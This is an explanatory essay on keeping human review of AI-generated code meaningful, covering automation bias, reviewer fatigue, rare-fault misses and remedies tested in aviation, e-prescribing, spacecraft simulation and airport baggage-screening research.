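# Keeping Human Review of AI-Generated Code Meaningful: Automation Bias, Reviewer Fatigue and the Remedies Tried

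## What code review does, and how a reviewer can fail

In code review, a programmer reads someone else's change to a piece of software before the change takes effect. Most teams keep all the files they build their program from in a shared codebase, and nobody edits the main copy directly. An author works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges them, or adds them to the main copy. A pull request ("change" for short) can touch one line or several thousand.

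Code review runs through a web tool such as GitHub. *Code Review in the Classroom* (2020) describes a sequence in which the author submits the code, reviewers comment on particular lines or propose edits, the two sides discuss them, and the author either patches the code or drops it. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), a patched version starts another round, and this continues until the reviewers decide to integrate the change or discard it. Automated tests usually run first, so the reviewer often opens a change that has already passed them. A careful reviewer then reads the altered lines, looks up the other parts of the program that depend on them, and checks whether the tests exercise the new behaviour. A careless reviewer approves the change without doing any of this, and that approval looks the same as a careful reviewer's.

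### What review is for

Code review was originally much more elaborate. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recounts that Michael Fagan's inspections at IBM, which he described in 1976, went through planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Most teams now do informal reviews every day.

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft in which finding defects was the main motivation for code review. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists other benefits, including knowledge transfer, team awareness, shared ownership of the code and a record of why the team made each decision. That record supports accountability. Someone other than the author has also approved the change and should be able to explain it when it breaks. When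 an AI system wrote the change, the approver may be the only person who has looked at it.

It is less clear whether review achieves its main aim of finding defects. Bacchelli and Bird, in a study that *The End of Code Review* cites, found that reviewers' comments are mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. *The End of Code Review* uses these findings to argue that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and submit code with little step-by-step human direction, should take over inspection from people. By contrast, *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) repeats an older figure that peer review routinely catches around 60% of defects. This evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because a tally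 of comments shows only what reviewers discussed, and calculating a detection rate also requires a count of the defects present. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that human review let few defects through before AI arrived.

### How much of the code AI writes

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code before February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share passed 90% of code contributions in September, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google put its share at 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall. Its *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) describes that code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

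Public projects are further behind in using coding agents. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 600 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in late August and found visible signs of a coding agent on 21% of them. The sample is small, and the count excludes agents that leave no visible sign.

The percentages are a poor guide to quality, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the share of AI-written code is no longer a very meaningful measure at the company, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. Volume matters more to a reviewer. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing, though a few very heavy users could raise that average. Anthropic warns that lines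 of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it, and other companies that adopted AI tools have already seen their backlog of unreviewed code grow.

### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes, ten of which contain a fault. The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer catches, so a reviewer who catches six of the ten has a hit rate of 0.6. One of those six might contain a loop that skips the last customer on a list. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, for example by sending back a correct loop in the belief that it skips the last customer. A reviewer who wrongly flags nine of the 90 sound changes has a false alarm rate of 0.1.

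The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the reviewer's decision threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before flagging it. Suppose a program builds a database query from pieces of text, which lets an attacker insert commands if any piece comes from a user. A reviewer with a low threshold blocks the change until the author shows where the text comes from, while one with a high threshold approves it unless an attack is plain to see. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, but a reviewer who has become worse at telling good code from bad catches fewer faults without raising fewer false alarms. A falling hit rate alone therefore does not show whether the reviewer's threshold has risen or their ability to tell good code from bad has declined.

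The number that matters to the users of the software is how many faults get past:

escaped faults = changes × share faulty × (1 − hit rate)

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes, 10% of them faulty, with a hit rate (the share of faults caught) of 0.6. Four faults escape. If the load doubles to 200 changes with the same fault rate, and the hit rate falls to 0.4, twelve escape. The number of escaped faults triples because there are twice as many faults and the reviewer misses 60% of them instead of 40%.

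| Changes | Share faulty | Hit rate | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.6 | 8 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.4 | 12 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 200 | 10% | 0 | 20 |

These inputs are illustrative, and the formula counts one fault per faulty change, weights trivial and grave faults equally, and leaves out faults that later testing may catch. Under the formula, better AI code could offset a heavier load. At 200 changes and an unchanged hit rate, halving the share of faulty changes brings escapes back to four. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly reached parity by mid-2026. At parity, the share of faulty changes would be the same as before, so escapes would still rise with several times the volume.

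The reviewer in the table's last row is a rubber stamp who approves changes whether or not they contain faults, so the hit rate is near zero. An approval rate cannot show this. If one reviewer sends back six of the ten faulty changes and nothing else, and another misses all ten but sends back six sound changes over variable names, both approve 94%. Even a 100% approval rate would be correct in a week when every change was sound.

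To measure a reviewer's hit rate, a team has to know where the faults were. It can insert known faults, called planted faults, or trace later breakdowns back to the changes that caused them. Anthropic used the second method to test its automated reviewer and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. This figure is useful for assessing the automated reviewer, but it gives no hit rate for people, because the set left out the faults that somebody had caught in time.

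### Fatigue and over-trust

Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In code review, a programmer might see "no issues found" from an AI reviewer and not open the file.

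Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis gives a code review example of each in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a missing error handler because no tool flagged it, and a commission error by accepting a suggested routine that duplicates an existing one.

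Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it develops after a tool has built up a good record. For example, after fifty sound changes from the same agent, the reviewer stops opening its test files. Automation bias can affect the review of even the first change if the tool's verdict looks authoritative enough.

People do not always defer to automated output. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people online to pick job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores, which participants could edit, and gave one group biased scores. About 60% of that group did not notice the bias even when asked about it directly, yet the group as a whole changed more scores than participants given unbiased ones. People may therefore rely less on a bad tool even when they can't say what is wrong with it. But the experiment concerned hiring, and a programmer's vague unease helps catch a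 fault only if it leads to a closer look. Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, called disuse, by rejecting sound automated output, as when a reviewer wastes time rewriting an agent's correct function by hand.

A different group of failures needs no trust in the machine at all:

- A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as time on a monitoring task goes on. The reviewer spots a file that the program never closes at ten in the morning and misses an identical one at noon.
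- The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the share of targets missed when targets are rare, which researchers have studied with simulated airport baggage. A reviewer who would notice a password left in the code if one change in five had one may pass over it when only one in 500 does.
- Habituation is a weakening response to something met repeatedly. If every change carries the warning "this modifies access permissions", the reviewer soon clicks past it, including on the day when it matters.

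The right remedy depends on whether reviewers are tired or trust the tool too much. Fatigue reduces their capacity to check code, whereas over-trust makes them less inclined to check it, even when they are rested and have only one short change to review. Shorter sessions, smaller changes or more reviewers could help with fatigue but would do little for over-trust. Reviewers who over-trust the tool need a reason to doubt it, such as experience of it being wrong or a rule that they write down their own judgment before seeing the tool's. Telling tired reviewers to be more sceptical would not address their fatigue.

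Fatigue and over-trust should also produce different patterns of missed defects. If fatigue is the cause, reviewers should catch a smaller share of defects as a session goes on and recover after a break, whoever wrote the code. If over-trust is the cause, they should miss more defects in changes an AI tool has endorsed than in equally faulty changes without an endorsement, and a break should not close that gap. In practice the two causes mix, since a tired reviewer has more reason to rely on the tool's verdict. The rarity of defects can also lead to misses, but it fits neither pattern well. A rested, suspicious reviewer who has found nothing in 300 changes may still need stronger evidence to flag a problem in the next one, or may stop searching sooner.

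### Why a fault in fluent code may be hard to see

Spinellis argues that AI-written code puts reviewers at a special disadvantage. Human programmers slip, misapply rules, try to hold too much in mind at once or misread ambiguous specifications, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. A language model generates code by predicting probable next pieces of text, so even its faulty code tends to look correct.

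A fault in code may leave little for a reviewer to see. Suppose a function called `is_expired` checks whether a login has expired, and its one working line is `return expires_at < now()`. The line is clear and tidy, but if `expires_at` holds universal time and `now()` gives the server's local time, a server in New York will accept logins for four or five hours after they expire. On a test machine set to universal time, every test will pass. The reviewer can find the fault only by checking where each value comes from, and tidy code gives less reason to check than clumsy code would.

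Spinellis also argues that a programmer who works unaided on unfamiliar code must understand it first or the attempt will fail, which keeps out people who do not know what they are doing. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its tests faces no such barrier, and may approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. People judge their own understanding badly. In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, students overrated how well they could explain devices such as a can opener or a photocopier.

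The argument is plausible, but Spinellis offers no measurements of reviewers, and parts of it apply to human code as well. When someone reviews a colleague's change, only the colleague has had to pass the gate. AI removes the assurance that at least one person understood the code. Not every AI fault is subtle, since a missing test is easy to find for anyone who looks for it. If the argument is right, reviewers will find a smaller share of the same faults when the code around them is fluent, or when they believe that a machine wrote it. Only experiments with known faults can check that, and researchers ran such experiments on pilots and doctors long before they ran them on programmers.

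## Pilots and prescribers who followed wrong automated advice

Flight simulators are good for measuring over-trust because researchers can decide exactly when the automation fails. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and figures of what is evidently the same experiment.

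Eighty students each spent a little over an hour at a simplified flight display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge moved into the red. There were 100 map and gauge events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right.

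Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). These misses are omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The group without the aid has no rate for these commission errors because it received no instructions.

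Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should set off "alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". Although students with the aid did much worse on the few events where it failed, they did better on average. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they gave about 83 right responses, against 72 for students without it. They also scored higher over the whole session, by 88.67 to 83.68 out of 100, even though the scoring seems to have credited the unaided students with all six of the wrong-instruction events, which they could not get wrong.

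These students underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it was about 94%. So a programmer who says that AI tools make many mistakes may still rely on them too much. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task.

### Why steady automation is harder to supervise

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether the pattern of an automated system's failures, as well as their number, affects how well people notice them. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between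 high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

A good record cannot be the whole explanation, since the constant group included people whose automation was consistently unreliable. More likely, busy people adjust how often they check to what they have seen lately. They check less often if nothing changes, and a sudden run of failures prompts them to look again. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, people had no reason to look away and detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

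In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) similarly concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A programmer who reviews an agent's changes between writing code and answering messages is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer.

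### Prescribing with right, wrong and no alerts

People can over-rely on automation even when they have only one task. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to enter lists of medicines for nine fictional patients each into a simulated prescribing system. Every list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient as ordered. For three patients, the system flagged the unsafe medicine. For another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. For the other three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. They could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them always to check the alerts against it.

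| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts cut total errors by 58.8%, and wrong alerts raised them by 86.6%. Those totals combine missed dangers, safe medicines left out and the students' own slips, such as miscopying a dose. Lyell and colleagues also write that students missed 28.7% more unsafe medicines with wrong alerts than with none. That is a rise of 28.7 percentage points, from 49.1% to 77.8%, or 58% in relative terms.

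The totals also allow a rough estimate of how often the alerts could be wrong before the system did more harm than good. If *p* is the share of patients for whom the alerts are wrong, errors reach the no-alert level when

132 × (1 − *p*) + 597 × *p* = 320

which gives a *p* of about 0.4. A system that was wrong for one patient in ten would therefore have prevented far more errors than it caused. The calculation treats a potentially lethal dose and a needlessly omitted medicine as equally bad. It also assumes that students would lean on the alerts to the same degree however accurate they were, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues point out that people over-rely more on highly accurate automation, so improving a tool can make its remaining failures harder to catch.

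The experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the system's failure to flag the real error, because whenever it missed that error it also raised a false alarm. Each list contained exactly one real error, so a student who had removed the wrongly flagged medicine might have thought the job was done. Similarly, a human code reviewer could deal with two trivial comments from an AI reviewer and then stop looking.

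Lyell and colleagues expected students to rely on the alerts more when the task was harder, but found no such effect. The simple cases contained six pieces of information and three medicines, and the complex ones contained 17 pieces and eight medicines. In some of the simple cases, the system interrupted the student with a dose calculation. When the alerts were wrong, students missed 79.2% of the unsafe medicines in simple cases, 79.3% in interrupted ones and 75.0% in complex ones.

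This is weak evidence that complexity is harmless. Students working without alerts also did about equally badly on simple and complex cases, missing 45.8% and 48.3%, so the complex cases may not have been much harder. The interruptions were mild too, since the half-finished order was still on the screen when the student returned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 2,000-line change is as easy to review as a 20-line one.

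The students were also inexperienced. Only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing, and as a group they missed about half of the unsafe medicines when working alone. Some made the opposite error and overrode correct alerts, for instance because the medicine was the patient's "usual dose". Practising doctors may rely on alerts more or less than these students did.

### Looking without seeing

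Only some of these errors happen because people fail to check the advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers could record what they checked. An automated aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it diagnosed the same fault correctly.

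Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the mistake had slowed down. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed a wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one understood that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

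Those numbers are small, but both experiments had similar results, which suggest that measuring review by activity can be misleading. A log may show that a reviewer opened all 14 files in a change, but not whether they took anything in.

Trained pilots have made the same kind of error. Manzey and colleagues recount an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid indicated whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. Pilots responded better with the aid than without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended a response, which suggests preferring AI reviewers that point out facts about a change over ones that recommend approval. The life-support experiment did not show a similar difference. Students followed the wrong diagnosis about as often whether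 the aid only diagnosed faults or also carried out the repair, but with 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What reduced the errors

General warnings are not enough to stop people from following wrong automated advice. The students in the flight, prescribing and life-support experiments all knew that the automation could be wrong, and many followed it anyway.

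Skitka tested several stronger measures in another flight experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction.

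One kind of training did help people resist wrong instructions. Skitka explained to some students what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember their training, which they don't have when an event goes unannounced.

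The failure of the second crew member is relevant to code review, where teams often respond to doubt by asking for another approval. Both crew members saw the same aid, and the co-pilot had other work to do. Two programmers are in a similar situation when they both read "no issues found" from the same AI reviewer and each have other work waiting. The experiment is weaker evidence about a second reviewer who has time set aside and does not see the tool's verdict.

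Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation, however, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same link among students and commercial pilots. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval may not make them feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so asking reviewers afterwards what they checked probably won't show reliably what they did.

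The largest improvements came from letting people see the automation fail. In the second life-support experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it was wrong again at the end, 4.5% of them followed it, compared with 20.4% of the students who had not seen it fail. Between those two errors, the first group opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it got more diagnoses right, but they kept checking. Manzey and colleagues report that an earlier training experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that people who had seen the aid fail checked more thoroughly.

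Experiencing one kind of automation failure does not prepare people for another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students on the same life-support task. During training, half of them experienced two faults that the aid failed to announce, while the rest were only told that such failures could happen. In the later test, 18.2% of the first group overlooked the first unannounced fault, compared with 80% of the second. At the next unannounced fault the figures were 18.2% and 22.2%, so the second group had learned about as much from one real failure as the first had from training. But when the aid announced a fault and diagnosed it wrongly, 74% of all the students accepted the diagnosis, and the training made no difference.

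Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion, since the training reduced errors but did not eliminate them. A software team trying such training would need to show its human reviewers both bugs the AI reviewer had missed and fixes it had wrongly recommended. How long the benefit would last is unknown. The groups were small, and the experiments covered in a few hours what Manzey and colleagues say takes months or years at work.

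### From gauges to code

In all of these tasks, participants had evidence against the automation already prepared for them. The flight students had accurate gauges on the same screen, the prescribers had a drug reference, and the life-support students could usually test a diagnosis by opening two to four readings. A code reviewer often has to produce the evidence. For the login check that mixed up two time zones, the reviewer would have to build the equivalent of a gauge, such as a display of both clocks side by side.

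The life-support experiments suggest that people skip more checks as checking takes more work. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid was the most automated were the most likely to skip these adjustments, which are the part of the task most like running the code. The decline was small, but the checks differed little in effort. Checking one doubtful line of code can take an hour, so reviewers may skip that far more often.

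Other differences favour the code reviewer. A gauge in the flight task returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a pull request stays open until someone decides what to do with it. The reviewer can ask the author for an explanation or request another test. Programmers who use coding agents every day also regularly see them fail, and seeing failures helped most in the laboratory.

Reviewers gain that experience only if they find out about the failure. After each round of training, Bahner and colleagues told students which faults they had missed. In a software company, a fault may surface weeks after the change is merged, and a different programmer may fix it. The person who approved the change then has no reason to check the next one more closely unless someone tells them about the fault.

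## Airport baggage screening: rare threats, planted images and time limits

Participants in the flight and prescribing experiments had plenty of errors to catch, but airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Code reviewers could end up in a similar position if AI-written code improves until only a few changes in a hundred contain a serious fault. Screeners also work quickly, often taking only about six seconds to search a bag, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019).

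### Why people miss rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images for targets and varied how many images contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies also found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

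As threats become rarer, people miss a larger share of them but a smaller number in total. Among 1,000 bags, a 7% miss rate on 500 threats lets 35 through, while a 30% miss rate on ten threats lets three through. Threats are 50 times rarer in the second case, but misses are only about 12 times rarer. If code reviewers behave similarly, halving the share of faulty changes will cut the number of faults they miss by less than half.

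Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why people miss rare threats. People may stop searching sooner because a long search so rarely finds anything. They may require stronger evidence before calling an object a threat. Or they may be worse at directing their attention to objects that resemble a threat, and so never look at the real one. In code review, these would correspond to ending the review after two files, letting an odd database query pass, and never looking at the faulty line.

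Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. This supports the explanation that people require stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, although people who stop searching early will also answer "nothing there" more often. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

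The shift was larger in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Since almost every image is harmless, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore suggest that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for jobs with little immediate feedback, which would include most code review. A tool that gave reviewers positive feedback for every sound change they approved might make them more lenient.

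Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as the explanation for searches of moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of their 60 participants' misses to drifting attention.

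### Remedies that failed or only raised suspicion

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) recounts the failure of several obvious remedies in the laboratory for people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them half of the display at a time. In other experiments, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly and the effect stayed as large as before. Filming people while they searched improved their detection in general but did not reduce the effect.

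Software teams could easily build equivalents, such as a merge button that stays locked for two minutes or a warning about unopened files. The baggage research and the life-support experiments both give little reason to expect much from either. In the life-support experiments, some students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that letting people correct hasty answers eliminated the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, in one experiment, but that other researchers could not replicate this. They looked instead for people who are good at finding rare targets. Among 141 students, measures of visual memory, vigilance, attention, introversion and performance on an easier search together explained more than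 half of the variation in rare-target search scores. None of those tests involved reading code.

Other remedies make people more suspicious without improving their accuracy in telling threats from harmless items. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms still increased false alarms and did not reduce misses.

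Motivation helped in some cases. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers searching for a letter but not those searching mammograms, while explaining the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers. The volunteers had no professional stake in the result, so a similar reminder may do less for engineers who already know why they review code.

### Planted targets in the laboratory

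Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they made rare targets seem common, in an experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). People searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, with targets in half of each burst, and gave feedback only during the bursts. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, though they also raised more false alarms. Two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who check cervical cells for cancer, found that the same approach also improved their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

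Becker and colleagues instead spread the planted targets through the task, one at a time. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In the test condition, some students also saw 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and the program circled the T in red after each one. Others saw 50 extra displays in a single burst, half of them with a T. Both arrangements raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or below.

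The second experiment tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. The 160 participants searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The hit rate for a letter rose more when that letter appeared more often among the planted targets. When every planted target was a T, participants became no better at finding an O.

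Eye tracking with another 32 people suggested why. With planted targets, the overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, but people looked at about the same number of objects before giving up (16.8 on average, against 16.5). They looked first at objects that resembled the letter that was planted more often. So the gain in this experiment came mainly from better guidance of where people looked, not from a longer search. But people in three of the four experiments took longer to answer "nothing there", and Becker and colleagues do not rule out that they also searched more persistently.

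A final experiment, with 81 people, compared planted targets with and without feedback. Across both groups, the hit rate for the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rarely planted letter could be chance. Planting worked even without feedback, apparently because people came to expect more targets. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, because an unnoticed planted target cannot change people's expectations. This is compatible with the finding that feedback after every image worsens the low-prevalence effect, because feedback on planted targets is only given when there was something to find.

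Letters are much easier to tell apart than good and bad code, and planting targets has greater drawbacks when the decision is harder. Chen and Howe simulated Australian breast screening, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative they tested, one person read each image and used the time saved for catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. These raised the apparent share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials and their purpose.

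When the targets were letters, there was weak evidence that catch trials beat double screening. In the more realistic version, participants had to distinguish fuzzy discs, representing tumours, from sharp-edged ones. Catch trials probably raised the hit rate there too, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants were no better at telling the discs apart. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The comparison is rough because only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment and the two procedures had different rules for confirming a finding. It also compares catch trials with adding a second reader, whereas a software team that cannot assign two reviewers to each change would need a comparison with a single unaided reader.

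### Fictitious threats in real bags

For years, airports have used threat image projection, which merges a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife with the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, they examine the image again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe other messages that appear when a screener misses a planted image or raises an alarm when none was planted.

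The system also scores screeners. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, many airports give extra training to screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum. These screeners must pass a test before they may screen bags again.

Such scores depend a lot on chance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They estimated the scores' reliability, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum, required about 100 planted images per screener, and the images had to be hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. Specialists recommend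 at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

With enough images, the scores predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The screeners knew the system was monitoring them, so the system does not depend on secrecy.

Planted images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport and estimated that 34% of such images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so screeners' scores on planted images are likely to overstate how many real threats they would catch.

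There is less evidence that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted it, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But authorities keep the performance data secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well airports choose the images or how often they show them.

### The 20-minute limit

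*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* also limits how long screeners at European airports may look at images. People screening cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes continuously, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) that the time limit on screening, which does not come from research on baggage, probably derives from older vigilance experiments. In those experiments, people watched for simple signals, and their detection often declined after about 15 minutes. The team's paper, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested the limit in the field.

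The field study ran for 18 weeks at an international airport. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while a control group of 19 kept to about 20 minutes. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Sessions averaged 35 minutes in the first group and 21 in the control group. The first group found 85.5% of the threats planted by threat image projection, and the control group found 85.7%.

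Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell significantly over time only when screeners were getting through images quickly, which applied to about 15% of images. As sessions went on, screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and colleagues interpret this as screeners saving effort rather than running out of capacity, but they could not confirm it because they could not measure false alarms. They suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

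Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in an earlier analysis of airport data, which Buser and colleagues summarise. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it held steady.

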